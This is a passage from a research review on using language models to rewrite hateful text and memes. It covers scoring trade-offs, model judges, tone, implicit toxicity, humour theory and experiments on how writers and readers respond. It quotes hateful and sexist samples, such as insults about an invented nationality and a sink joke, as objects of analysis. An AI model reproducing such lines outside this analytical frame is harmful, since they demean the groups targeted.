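The gap between strong and mild items is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the votes, but it rests on 60 texts, one small model and unvalidated labels. Park wrote or selected half of the texts and deliberately excluded slurs and attacks on protected groups from that half. The other half came from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, where posts labelled "hate speech" counted as strong and those labelled "offensive" as mild. The study is therefore only partly about hate, and Park warns against using its labels to decide which method to use on a text.

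### Whoever sets λ picks the winner

Developers cannot ask 31 people about every rewrite, so they often combine toxicity and similarity in one number. Park examines a common form of it:

*Q* = *λ* × (toxicity reduction) + (1 − *λ*) × (similarity)

The weight *λ* runs from 0, where only similarity counts, to 1, where only the removal of toxicity does. On the 30 HateXplain items, confined edits averaged 0.424 for toxicity reduction and 0.911 for similarity. Free rewriting averaged 0.527 and 0.862. The two methods tie when

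0.424*λ* + 0.911(1 − *λ*) = 0.527*λ* + 0.862(1 − *λ*)

0.049(1 − *λ*) = 0.103*λ*

*λ* = 0.049 / 0.152 ≈ 0.32

Below that, confined edits have the higher average, and above it free rewriting does. The number of individual items that each method wins changes in much the same way:

| *λ* | *Q*, confined edits | *Q*, free rewriting | Items won by confined edits, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.911 | 0.862 | 26 |
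| 0.2 | 0.814 | 0.795 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 0.716 | 0.728 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 0.619 | 0.661 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.527 | 7 |

The choice of *λ* therefore determines the winner, and the data provide no basis for choosing it. Because the two scores are on different scales, a weight of 0.32 does not mean that toxicity matters about a third as much as everything else. Park used 0.6 for the main comparison and says that no value of *λ* represents human judgment.

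Training uses the same kind of weight. Yu and colleagues rewarded their model for both non-toxicity and similarity, and tried several weights for non-toxicity. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic rewrites from 92.9% to 96.0% and lowered similarity from 84.5 to 82.4. They chose 5. These changes are small, but a platform that trained a rewriter this way would be using a weight its users never see to decide how much meaning to give up for safety.

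Asking another model to judge does not solve the problem, at least with the models tested. Park put the annotators' question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both preferred free rewriting overall, but neither showed the difference between strong and mild texts. On items where both the annotators and the model reached a verdict, chance-corrected agreement was 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This counts against letting GPT-4o mini approve its own rewrites, as in ParaDeHate, although a yes-or-no question about toxicity is easier than a choice between two decent rewrites. Newer models may also be better judges.

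### Anger is part of the message

A rewrite can keep every fact and still misrepresent how the writer feels. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who complains rudely about a slow delivery. A model makes the complaint so courteous that the service agent misreads the customer's feelings. The researchers showed annotators 100 toxic Chinese texts, each with one rewrite that kept the emotional tone and one that was over-polite. The annotators preferred the rewrite that kept the tone in 79 cases and the over-polite one in 21. The preference is clear, although the researchers asked which version better preserved the writer's intent while removing toxicity, which somewhat favoured the faithful rewrite.

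Models often fail to rewrite hateful text in a neutral tone. Wang and colleagues tested 17 models and used a classifier to label the rewrites as toxic, neutral or polite. OpenAI's o1 was over-polite in only 5% of cases, but 39% of its rewrites were still classified as toxic. DeepSeek-R1 produced fewer toxic rewrites (21%) but more over-polite ones (also 21%), a trade-off in tone similar to the one Park's annotators described.

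The result does not extend to hate speech, because Wang and colleagues removed it beforehand as unsuitable for rewriting. They kept texts whose abuse seemed to come from anger or frustration. Annotators still rejected 2,856 of the remaining 5,132 texts (56%) as too toxic to rewrite, and another 709 because they weren't toxic. The finished dataset has 1,556 texts.

### Hate without rude words

Confined edits work only when there is a harmful word to change. The 2025 Multilingual Text Detoxification competition asked teams to remove toxicity from texts in 15 languages. One entry, which came ninth, used a list to mark toxic words, rewrote the text, and repeated the process if a classifier still rated the result toxic. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system handled swear words and open insults well but often missed sarcasm,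 stereotypes and pressure. In a message demanding to know the size of someone's "boobs", for example, it changed the word to "breasts" but left the harassing demand in place.

Another text called New Zealanders "a pack of" something obscene, and the system rewrote it as "New Zealanders need to get a mention". Lai-Lopez and colleagues list this as a failure on implicit toxicity and say that a stereotype remains. The output looks more like nonsense than a stereotype, and the toxicity of the original was explicit. The second pass through the system sometimes returned "Please be kind" whatever the input had been. This reply changes the subject, but a toxicity classifier would still rate it as non-toxic.

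This was a modest system, and a strong model of 2026 would surely do better on these examples. But Yu and colleagues list implicit toxicity as a weakness of their system too. They attribute this to a lack of examples in the training data, and add that people cannot always recognise implicit toxicity either.

### A better result, in Arabic

The most favourable evidence comes from newer models. For *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 10,500 harmful Arabic posts, each in standard Arabic and three regional varieties. Three native speakers, who did not know that a machine had written the texts, checked all eight versions of 300 posts. They found that the rewrites removed the offence in 87% to 93% of cases and preserved the meaning in 86% to 93%, depending on the model and the variety.

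Gemini did best in standard Arabic, with 92.9% and 92.6%. If both figures cover the same judgments, at least 85% of those rewrites met both requirements. That is much better than the earlier studies would suggest. The annotators also agreed well.

Part of the improvement comes from selection. El-Haj rejected refusals and rewrites that substantially changed the meaning, and had the models try again. A native speaker also reviewed the regenerated versions before the annotators saw any rewrites. The figures therefore reflect repeated attempts and a human check, which are reasonable when building a dataset but which a user requesting a single automated rewrite would not get.

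The annotators also found new content in 12% to 18% of Gemini's rewrites and in about 24% of GPT-5's regional ones. For GPT-5's Gulf Arabic rewrites, the figures for preserved meaning and new content add up to 116%, so in at least 16% of cases an annotator must have judged that the rewrite preserved the meaning but added content.

Whether a rewrite preserves the meaning also depends on how strictly meaning is defined. In El-Haj's example, "No, you are the dog, you pig" became "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner". El-Haj says this preserves the criticism. The rewrite does keep the hostility and its target, but by a strict standard it changes the meaning, because it replaces an insult with a complaint about behaviour that the original didn't mention.

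### When the hate is the whole message

Two more invented posts about Karvonians differ in what is left once the attack is removed. Removing it from "Thieving Karvonians have put the bus fare up again" leaves a complaint about bus fares, which the writer may well want to make. The only claim in "Karvonians are thieves" is the hateful one, so a rewrite must either keep that claim and remain hateful or lose the post's entire meaning. A better model wouldn't help, because the instructions to remove the hate and preserve the meaning contradict each other for this post.

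Khondaker and colleagues built this category into DetoxLLM. They call a text non-detoxifiable if nobody can remove the toxicity without altering the meaning. DetoxLLM rewrites such a text anyway, and a second program compares the two versions and warns the user if the meaning has changed. They tested the warning on a mix of texts that ParaDetox's human writers had been unable to clean and texts that people had rewritten successfully. The program could recognise the category, though not reliably. It was right 83% of the time, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer.

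Softening a hateful claim can leave it hateful. "In my experience, Karvonians are not always honest" is fluent, calm and close to the original, and it might well pass a toxicity classifier, so it would count as an excellent detoxification by the three usual measures. But it still marks a nationality as morally inferior, which meets the definition of hate that Kiela and colleagues used. The instructions for AraDetox could lead to the same result. Models had to keep the target and the stance while removing discriminatory expressions, which is possible only if the stance itself isn't discriminatory. Some of the high scores may therefore come from politely hostile rewrites that annotators accepted as inoffensive.

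A better objection is that people often mean more than they write. Someone who writes "Karvonians are thieves" may have had a bicycle stolen, in which case "Someone stole my bike and I'm furious" would be a good correction because it says what they meant. But a model that sees only the original sentence can't know about the bicycle, so it would have to ask the writer or make something up. This favours rewriting before posting, when the writer can reject a guess, and is a serious problem for rewriting in transit.

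In other cases the abuse is incidental, and detoxification works as intended. One post in ParaDeHate, written during a golf championship, uses a slur for disabled people and calls for someone to choke a spectator who keeps shouting "mashed potatoes". In the rewrite, the writer asks for somebody to stop the spectator and calls the shouting annoying. This removes the slur and the violence but keeps the irritation, and the writer seems to lose nothing.

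Another post in the same collection repeats Donald Trump's remark that the congresswoman Maxine Waters has a low IQ, then lists racist and sexist insults that the writer says Trump forgot to add. These insults were all the writer had contributed, and the model replaced them with a statement that Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors".

Nobody has measured how common each type is. The closest estimates are the 30% of posts that GPT-4o mini never rewrote and the 56% that the Chinese annotators rejected. Neither is a good estimate, because both include texts that a patient writer could rewrite successfully. The hardest texts tend to be excluded before anyone computes a success rate, so the published rates mostly describe texts that had something worth keeping besides the abuse.

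The bridge meme belongs in the same category as "Karvonians are thieves". The line about the group project keeps the meme's picture and the structure of its joke, but this would not improve its score on any of the three measures.

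## Research on humour: whether the joke survives

The rewritten line about the group project no longer mentions Karvonians, but people may still laugh at it. Psychologists have several explanations for why people laugh, and these differ on what a rewriter can remove from a joke while keeping it funny.

According to incongruity theory, people laugh when two things that don't belong together turn out to fit, and according to superiority theory, they laugh because somebody else looks foolish. McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, object that both theories cover too much. Killing a relative by accident is incongruous and puts the killer above the victim, but hardly anyone would find it funny. McGraw and Warren argue that people laugh at a benign violation, something that seems both wrong and all right at the same time. It can break a rule of morals, manners or grammar, or just an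 expectation. It can seem all right because another rule allows it, because the person doesn't care much about the rule it breaks, or because it feels remote.

The three accounts give these predictions for the bridge meme:

| Account | What has to survive | "My group project, week nine" | "Teamwork builds bridges!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruity | A mismatch that makes sense on a second look | Survives, since project and bridge both stopped halfway | Lost |
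| Benign violation | Something wrong that does no harm | Survives as a small failing that the poster admits to | Lost |
| Superiority | Somebody to look down on | Survives in part, at the expense of the poster's group | Lost |

The last column assumes that readers take the slogan as sincere. They might instead read it as sarcasm, because it appears over a bridge that stops in mid-air, and find it the funnier of the two, even though the model wasn't producing a joke. The superiority row also depends on the reader. A joke about students is just as funny to someone who laughed at the gap in the bridge, but it offers little to someone who laughed at the original because he looks down on Karvonians.

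McGraw and Warren's first experiment comes close to testing over-modification. They gave 66 people on a university campus four short stories, each in two versions that differed by a few words. In one story, a man either snorts his dead father's ashes or buries them. Averaged over the four stories, 44% of people reported laughing at the improper version and 5% at the proper one. This fits the benign-violation account, but it fits incongruity theory just as well, because snorting ashes is also much stranger than burying them.

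In one of four stories, a pork company hired a rabbi as its spokesperson, and 62% of participants laughed, compared with 12% when it hired a farmer. Only 21% thought that hiring the rabbi was wrong. The joke depends on the rabbi but attacks nobody, so a corrector that treated every mention of a religion as suspect would ruin it for no benefit. Across the four stories, more people laughed when fewer thought the behaviour wrong. The least funny story was about a woman stealing the staff's tips at a wedding, which 94% condemned and 32% laughed at. Four stories can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a joke needs some violation, though not necessarily a serious one, so it may be possible to soften a joke and keep it funny.

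Two of the later experiments, both very small, bear on harm. In one, students read about a man's indecent behaviour with his kitten. Eleven of 18 were amused when the kitten purred and 5 of 18 when it whined, although nearly everyone was disgusted in both cases. The other described a church raffling off a Hummer, a large and showy car, which amused 12 of 13 students who never went to church and 16 of 26 who did. If that pattern holds for memes, the people a joke concerns will find it less funny than bystanders do.

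### What the group is doing in the joke

Whether a considerate rewrite can exist depends largely on the role of the group.

Some jokes involve a group but don't depend on belittling it. Sharma and Patil include a meme in which someone comforts a non-binary friend, whom people keep misgendering, with the words "their their". The pun only makes sense because the friend is non-binary, but it doesn't mock them, so the meme needs no correction. Sharma and Patil point out that changing the pun to "it it" would make the meme dehumanising, so a clumsy edit could add hate. If someone has added a slur to a joke of this kind, a rewriter can delete the slur and keep the joke.

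Whether a disparaging joke survives rewriting depends on whether another target could replace the group it mocks. Two jokes used in the experiments in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023) show the difference. In one joke, Google must be female because it makes suggestions before you have finished your sentence. This works as well if Google is like your boss, because the joke is about autocomplete. In the other, women have small feet so that they can stand closer to the sink. That joke fails if the boss replaces women, because the stereotype is the punchline. It has no considerate version, and any replacement would have to be a different joke.

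The bridge meme resembles the Google joke. There is no well-known stereotype about Karvonian engineering, so the joke works with any incompetent builder in the Karvonians' place. This makes it easier to save than a meme that relied on a familiar prejudice about a real nationality.

In satire, the group may only appear to be the target. Suppose the caption read, "My uncle, whose shed fell on him: 'Karvonians build everything this way.'" The insult is still there, but the joke is on the uncle. Deleting the insult would destroy the satire, because the uncle needs something foolish to say. A considerate rewrite is possible, but it has to keep the prejudice visible and make the real target clearer. *Beyond Accuracy* found that vision-language models tend to miss irony, so they may well cut the wrong line. Satire is also hard for human judges, including Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the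 company's moderation decisions. Some people who post hateful memes call them satire to avoid blame.

"Legitimate humour" could therefore mean a joke that attacks nobody for a protected characteristic. This is the simplest definition, but it leaves borderline cases. In *Labels or Input?*, a human evaluator rejected a model's hatefulness score for a meme about the atomic bombings of Japan. The paper classes the meme as edgy or historical humour because it refers to the event without hostility towards Japanese people, though a survivor's family might disagree. For rewriting, a more useful definition is the part of a joke that is still funny once the attack is removed. By that definition, the Google joke contains some legitimate humour and the sink joke contains none, although both are sexist.

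### Jokes as permission

Ford and Ferguson's *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004) explains how a disparaging joke can do harm even when the teller says they are only joking. According to their prejudiced norm theory, listeners who accept a joke as funny stop judging its content seriously and infer that people in this setting tolerate such remarks. Those who were already prejudiced then feel freer to act on it. A later review by Ford, Richardson and Petit, *Disparagement humor and prejudice* (2015), also concludes that such jokes make existing prejudice easier to express rather than creating it. The effect seems to depend on the target. McLatchie and Thomae report that earlier experiments found it for jokes about Muslims and gay men, about whom public attitudes are mixed, but not for jokes about terrorists or politicians.

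In a 2001 experiment, Ford and two colleagues asked men to imagine being managers who had made sexist remarks to a new female employee. Men with hostile attitudes to women felt less bad about the remarks after reading sexist jokes than after reading other jokes. They also felt less bad after the sexist jokes than after sexist statements that weren't funny, so the humour itself seemed to matter.

The most alarming claim from this line of research, that sexist jokes make men high in hostile sexism more inclined to rape, has not held up. In 2013, Thomae and Viki had 107 people read mostly sexist or mostly non-sexist jokes. The men then read descriptions of date rape and reported whether they would have behaved like the man in them. Sexist jokes appeared to raise this "rape proclivity" among men high in hostile sexism, but the result was borderline (the interaction coefficient was 0.09, with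 *p* = 0.05). McLatchie and Thomae repeated the study with 268 and then 262 men, and registered their plans in advance. The coefficients were −0.12 and −0.04, the opposite direction from the original. Across all three studies the Bayes factor was 0.04, which means the results were about 25 times as likely if there was no such effect as under the effect they had specified.

Thomae deserves credit for helping to overturn her own result. But the replications didn't check that participants were paying attention, and participants rated the supposedly neutral jokes as fairly sexist, which narrowed the contrast. One neutral joke was about a leper who couldn't take his foot off the accelerator. Disease is on the list of protected characteristics that Van and Wu gave GPT-4o, so the comparison was partly between two kinds of disparagement. McLatchie and Thomae caution that the wider theory may still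 hold, since they tested only one extreme outcome.

Women may react to sexist comedy differently from men. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy*, 154 women and 230 men watched either a sexist or a non-sexist clip of the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik. The sexist clip slightly lowered the women's ambition to lead, but not the men's.

On a funniness scale from 1 to 7, McLatchie and Thomae's sexist sets of jokes averaged 3.97 and 4.22, and the control sets averaged 3.81 and 3.98. A joke evidently doesn't have to be sexist to be as funny as a sexist one. However, the researchers chose different jokes for the sexist and control sets so that they would match, and nobody in these experiments rewrote a joke. The ratings therefore support writing a new joke, but they don't show whether a particular sexist joke would still be funny after an edit.

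### Laughing at different jokes

Satire raises a further problem because two people can laugh at the same line for opposite reasons. Stephen Colbert used to host a television show as a pompous conservative commentator, and he almost never broke character. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, showed 332 American students a three-minute clip of him interviewing Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host, about reporting on the Iraq war. They asked the students whether Colbert was funny and whether he meant what he said.

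The more conservative the students were, the more they thought that Colbert was only pretending to joke and really meant his attacks on liberals. Each step on a seven-step political scale added 0.377 to their score for this belief (standard error 0.077). The effect was real but not large, with political views accounting for about 6% of the variation after allowing for party, sex and how often students watched the show. Women were more likely than men to think he meant the attacks, by a margin equal to about four steps on the political scale.

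Conservatism made no detectable difference to how funny students found him (0.017 per step on a five-point scale, standard error 0.044). LaMarre and colleagues conclude that both sides found him equally funny, which is a little too strong because the figures still allow a gap of about half a point between the most liberal and most conservative students. The researchers also call the study an experiment, but everyone watched the same clip, so it cannot show that politics caused the misreading.

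A funniness score cannot show how the audience understood the joke. Colbert's colleague Jon Stewart would laugh at himself or step out of character, so viewers knew how to take him. A meme has no presenter to give such cues, and whoever reposts it may leave out the comments that explained it. The uncle with the shed could find many admirers who share his view of Karvonians. This risk is a reason to make satire clearer before posting it, but it hardly justifies a platform removing the apparent insult in transit, because that would take the joke away from everyone who understood it.

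### Removing a joke and writing one

Language models could remove humour before they were much good at adding it. *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz et al., 2024) used models to edit the humour out of human-written jokes, to create closely matched pairs of funny and unfunny texts for training humour detectors. The models did this well, but they were inconsistent at turning plain headlines into satire and fell short of satirical writers.

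A meme corrector also has to distinguish the humour from the attack. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes HumorDB, which tests a similar ability. It includes pairs of pictures that differ only in the element that makes one of them funny. Vision-language models did better than chance on the test but worse than people.

Models do better when they can start afresh. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025) compared memes made by people, by people working with a model, and by the model alone. On average, raters preferred the model's memes, though the funniest ones came from people working without it. But writing a good meme about a bridge is a different task from preserving someone else's joke about one. The kind rewrites in *PrismAgent*, the hate detector described earlier, mix the two tasks. Ding and colleagues told the model to keep the words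 if they were already kind, and otherwise to produce something short and punchy in the tone of "wholesome humor, gentle teasing, or online positivity". The new caption had to fit the picture but did not have to keep any of the old joke, so a pleasant joke about the river would meet the instructions as well as "My group project, week nine" would.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and are probably funnier, but it is hard to say by how much, since even Nie and colleagues had no score for humour.

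### When the targets write the joke

The people a meme attacks can also rewrite it themselves. Queeresilience's *Reframing Hate into Power* is a lesson plan for an LGBTQ+-themed workshop of up to an hour for 15- to 19-year-olds. Each small group turns one or two hateful messages into powerful, funny or absurd memes. "You don't belong here" might become "We belong everywhere". One sample meme shows the singer Cher as a divine figure, which suits a message that begins "God hates".

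A model could produce "We belong everywhere" in a second. But if it returned that line to the person who had written "You don't belong here", it would attribute the target's reply to the attacker. The workshop's memes are meant to answer the original message, not preserve its meaning, and the answer works because the reader knows who is speaking. Similarly, a Karvonian who posted the bridge with the caption "Some assembly required" could be joking about home. From a stranger who had just been mocking Karvonians, the same caption might look like more mockery.

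The lesson plan warns that hateful messages can hurt participants even as examples, that a group can press someone to joke about a painful experience, and that a meme can turn into mockery without anyone intending it. Participants may choose how much to share. As evidence that the exercise helps, the plan cites studies of memes during the pandemic, but those studies did not test the exercise. Its warnings also apply to software, since a tool that automatically offered someone a funny version of an insult aimed at them would not let them decide when they were ready to laugh about it.

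### A test that could settle it

Researchers would first need hateful memes whose authors they can reach, which rules out the Facebook collection. They could ask people for memes that they had posted, or wanted to post, and that others found hateful, and sort them by the role of the group. Each meme would then come in five versions:

- the original
- a correction by a model
- a correction by a comedy writer
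- the same picture with a bland slogan
- the same picture with a new joke, by a model that has not seen the old caption

Members of the targeted group and bystanders would each see only one version of each meme, without knowing where it came from. Authors will recognise their own memes, but they can judge the other versions without knowing who wrote them. Some raters will have seen the original before, so the researchers should ask about that afterwards and analyse those ratings separately.

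Everyone would rate from 1 to 7 how funny the meme is and how much it hurts or would hurt, and explain in a sentence what the joke is and who it is on. The Colbert study shows why the explanation is needed. Authors would then mark which explanations match what they had meant, and choose the versions they would be willing to post. An earlier thesis, *Why Disparagement Humor Is Funny* (Rice, 2024), used average ratings of both funniness and offence to choose memes about Joe Biden and Floridians.

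The slogan provides a baseline for how much of the humour survives:

*R* = (*F*<sub>rewrite</sub> − *F*<sub>slogan</sub>) / (*F*<sub>original</sub> − *F*<sub>slogan</sub>)

Here *F* is the average funniness rating. If the original scores 4, the slogan 2 and the rewrite 3.5, then *R* is 0.75. If the original is no funnier than the slogan, there was no joke to preserve and *R* is meaningless, but the hurt ratings still count.

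The groups of raters would have to be fairly large. In McLatchie and Thomae's studies, the standard deviation of the funniness ratings was between 1.35 and 1.82. By a common rule of thumb, the number of raters needed per version is 16 times the square of the standard deviation, divided by the square of the difference one wants to detect. Detecting a difference of half a point would therefore take about 117 to 212 targets and as many bystanders for each version. The two groups need separate samples because pooling them would hide the difference that the results for churchgoers hinted at.

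A correction should pass only if a single version of the meme is still funny to bystanders, no longer hurts the targets, and is something the author would post. If the model's corrections score about the same as the slogans, the model is sanitising the memes. If they are funny but no closer to what the authors meant than jokes by a model that never saw the caption, the model is replacing the jokes with new ones. Corrections should do best where the group is incidental to the joke and worst where a stereotype is the punchline. If they do equally well on both, the group's role matters less than it seems to.

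## Experiments with people: what rewriting does to writers and readers

No published experiment appears to give people corrected hateful memes and measure how they react. Van and Wu's raters judged hundreds of corrected memes, but weren't asked how the memes made them feel or what they would have done with them. The closest experiments use text, such as chats about gun policy and Korean news comments. Few involve hate, and none tests jokes.

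### Asking writers to think again

In a Twitter experiment described in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), the platform asked some users to reconsider an offensive tweet just before they posted it. They cancelled 9% of these tweets, revised 22%, and posted the rest unchanged. Only 37% of the revisions, or about 8% of all prompted tweets, were less offensive than the original. Overall, the prompted users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets. Twitter did not suggest new wording, and the effect might have been larger if it had.

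For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 and paired those who wanted stricter American gun laws with those who didn't. In some pairs, chosen at random, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, offered one person three alternatives to what they had just typed, at every other turn. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one only made the message more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them, or keep the original.

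Writers accepted 1,798 of GPT-3's 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. That rate is uncertain, because the paper's analysis of tone covers "all 899" messages that a suggestion replaced, which is exactly half of 1,798. Partners of writers who received at least one suggestion rated their conversations 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without GPT-3 did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect opponents' views, and about 6 points higher on it in chats that reached the full four suggestions. Only 44% of participants were in chats that long. The writers didn't rate their own conversations any higher, though their respect for opponents' views rose by nearly as much as their partners' did. GPT-3's help did not change anyone's views on guns, and Argyle and colleagues detected none of the benefits almost three months later.

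This is good evidence that a small, optional change of wording can help the person who reads it, at least for a while. But the experiment was quite different from meme correction. GPT-3 suggested rewordings however polite the message already was, and two of its three techniques added an acknowledgement of the other person, whereas a corrector removes an attack. The partners were also talking to each other, while Karvonians are usually not in the chat when somebody posts the bridge meme.

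People who join a study of political conversation may be easier to help than people who post abuse. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited from the second group. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, they invited users whose comments the moderators had removed and a classifier had rated as toxic. About 12% agreed, giving 893 participants. Some went into a control group and the rest received a message from one of five chatbots. The first three chatbots asked about the removed comment, and two of those used stories or the community's rules to explain what was wrong with it. Many users found them condescending, so Foote and colleagues built two gentler ones that asked about online behaviour in general.

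With the gentler chatbots, the share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some users thanked the chatbot or promised to do better, and one accused it of enforcing "namby-pamby speech patterns". Over the next four weeks, however, none of the five groups differed significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were or how often moderators removed them. A small effect could have gone undetected. Users who had been more toxic beforehand tended to have more hostile conversations, so the people most receptive to the chatbots may have been mainly those with little to improve.

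These chatbots discussed a user's behaviour afterwards and did not rewrite anything before it was posted. A rewriting tool could still succeed with one meme even if its author posted something just as bad the following week. But one argument for correction is that it teaches people which part of a joke was the problem, and the Reddit result gives reason to doubt that such lessons last. Several users already knew their comments were toxic and said so.

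### Whose words they are afterwards

A writer can accept a rewrite that misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults each write paragraphs on three political propositions. An AI model then produced a version of each paragraph from the writer's full text, their bullet points, or only a number for how strongly they agreed. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between it and their own paragraph. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

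Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. They edited the AI text only 23% of the time, and mostly lightly. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI version made writers seem to readers 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry. It also made them seem better educated. Writers were happy to seem clearer and better informed, but most did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them about these effects. The warning changed neither how often they edited the AI text nor how often they preferred it.

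The distortion was smallest when the AI rewrote a full paragraph, with an average shift of 4.8 points across 20 scales, compared with 10.5 when the AI had only the number. This is mildly encouraging for meme correction, which always starts from something the author chose to post. But a corrector has to alter the message, which nobody had told these models to do.

In another follow-up, the AI wrote several versions and the researchers' software picked the one predicted to best match the writer's own stance. This cut the false extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text also fell, from 59% to 49%. A company that tunes its rewriter to whatever users accept may therefore end up with the less faithful version.

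For replies to other people's posts, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, ran a randomised trial with 550 social media users. The participants answered two posts that cast doubt on vaccines, and then rated their own answers from 1 to 7. One group wrote a draft that an AI tool could then rewrite, and another wrote without help:

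| Writers' ratings of their own replies | AI rewriting | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 6.16 | 5.69 |
| Sounds like me | 5.74 | 6.28 |
| Reflects what I think | 6.18 | 6.35 |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. Writers felt that the tool had kept their thoughts but lost some of their tone. They were neither more nor less willing to post the result. Their willingness depended mainly on how effective they thought their reply was, and hardly at all on whether it sounded like them. That may be different for a joke, where tone is much of what the author offers. The writers rated their own replies, so the ratings don't measure whether the replies would have convinced anyone.

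*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* reports a much smaller test, in which ten people answered hate speech first alone and then with a tool that offered three editable drafts. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher, especially for empathy. Choosing among drafts and making small edits helped the writers feel responsible for the text, but some wanted to be angry, and the tool kept steering them towards empathy. Each reply took 3.9 minutes with the tool and 2.5 without it.

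The loss of ownership may be greater when the text is personal. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about something stressful and then read a version that GPT-4o had reframed more constructively. Nie and colleagues' cheerful memes use the same idea, reappraisal. Most participants felt less negative afterwards. They also felt that the new text was less authentic and less their own, although it came closer to the person they would like to be. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement in mood may have come with time. Someone who accepts "My group project, week nine" may similarly find the new joke nicer but less like themselves.

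Readers may also notice the rewriting. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into online discussion groups of five, some of which had AI tools. The tool most like a corrector gave feedback on a draft before the writer posted it. In those groups, comments were longer, drew more dislikes, and received worse ratings from the people they answered. Participants also suspected 39% of the others of using AI, compared with 14% in groups that had no AI. These results look quite different from those of Argyle and colleagues, probably because GPT-3's suggestions in the gun chats were meant specifically to make the partner feel understood.

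### Whether polite prejudice does more harm

Readers might consider a softened insult such as "In my experience, Karvonians are not always honest" when "Karvonians are thieves" would put them off. If so, a rewriter that removed only the rudeness would help bigots. A fair test would present the same prejudiced claim in a crude and a civil version and measure what readers come to believe, but each existing experiment covers only part of this.

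Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, come closest to keeping the claim constant. They had 80 people act as moderators for a fictional Korean news site, where they read 100 real comments, half of them hateful, and decided which to delete. For some participants, GPT-4o had replaced the offensive expressions with euphemisms. One comment blamed women for Korea's "downfall", and the softened version blamed them for its "embarrassing moment". Other participants saw the original wording with the target hidden, and a fourth group had both changes but could click to see the original. Each group had 20 people:

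| | Original comments | Softened wording | Target hidden | Both, original on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 | 3.58 |
| Drop in mood score during the task | 10.1 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Rise in fatigue score | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 67% | 54% | 71% |
| Minutes taken | 18 | 26 | 18 | 25 |

People who read the softened comments rated them 0.28 points less hateful, even though the comments still blamed women, which supports the objection. But they deleted at least as many of them, so the euphemisms didn't lead them to let hate through. (The differences in deletions are not statistically significant.) These readers knew from the start that the site softened the wording, and some guessed at what lay behind it. Readers who didn't know this might be more lenient.

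Softening the comments had no measurable effect on the moderators' mood or fatigue, although 75% of those who had the feature said it protected their well-being. The study was too small to settle this. By the rule of thumb used earlier for humour ratings, groups of 20 can reliably show only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Moderators also took eight minutes longer to get through the softened comments, perhaps partly because each came with up to three alternative wordings, and the extra exposure may have cancelled out a benefit. In interviews, people who had read the originals worried about absorbing the commenters' opinions, and some who had read softened versions said they worried less. If they were right, softening made readers less likely to absorb the prejudice, whereas the objection predicts that it makes them more likely to.

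Two other experiments measured donations of real money. In *Wie gefährlich ist der Hass im Netz?* ("How dangerous is online hate?", 2019), people read comments under news articles about refugees and could then donate to charity. Hateful comments reduced donations to a refugee organisation by worsening attitudes to refugees, and increased donations to an organisation for homeless people. Negative comments in civil language had no comparable effect. In *Online Hate Does Not Stay Online*, Weber, Viehmann and colleagues (2020) gave 253 people five euros to keep or donate to refugee aid. This time, both hateful and civil negative comments reduced donations. Hate worked more strongly through implicit attitudes, the quick associations that people may not be aware of.

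The two experiments had conflicting results on whether civil hostility does harm, but neither suggests that it does more harm than open hate. They can't settle the question, because a civil comment may also make a milder claim than a hateful one, so tone may not be the only difference. If Weber and colleagues are right, though, refugees would still be worse off if a platform made every comment about them polite than if people had read neutral comments.

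The stronger evidence for the objection concerns the speaker. In *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023), American liberals wrote tweets against the movement to defund the police. When a tweet implied that its author had first read credible scientific evidence, other people saw the author as less prejudiced and punished them less, and liberals were more willing to post it. In similar experiments, a rationale also made it easier for conservatives to express opposition to immigrants. In related work, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues found that people were substantially more likely to make an intolerant donation if others would know that they had seen an argument for it. A fluent rewriting model could easily supply a respectable reason of this kind by turning a sneer into a concern about crime statistics.

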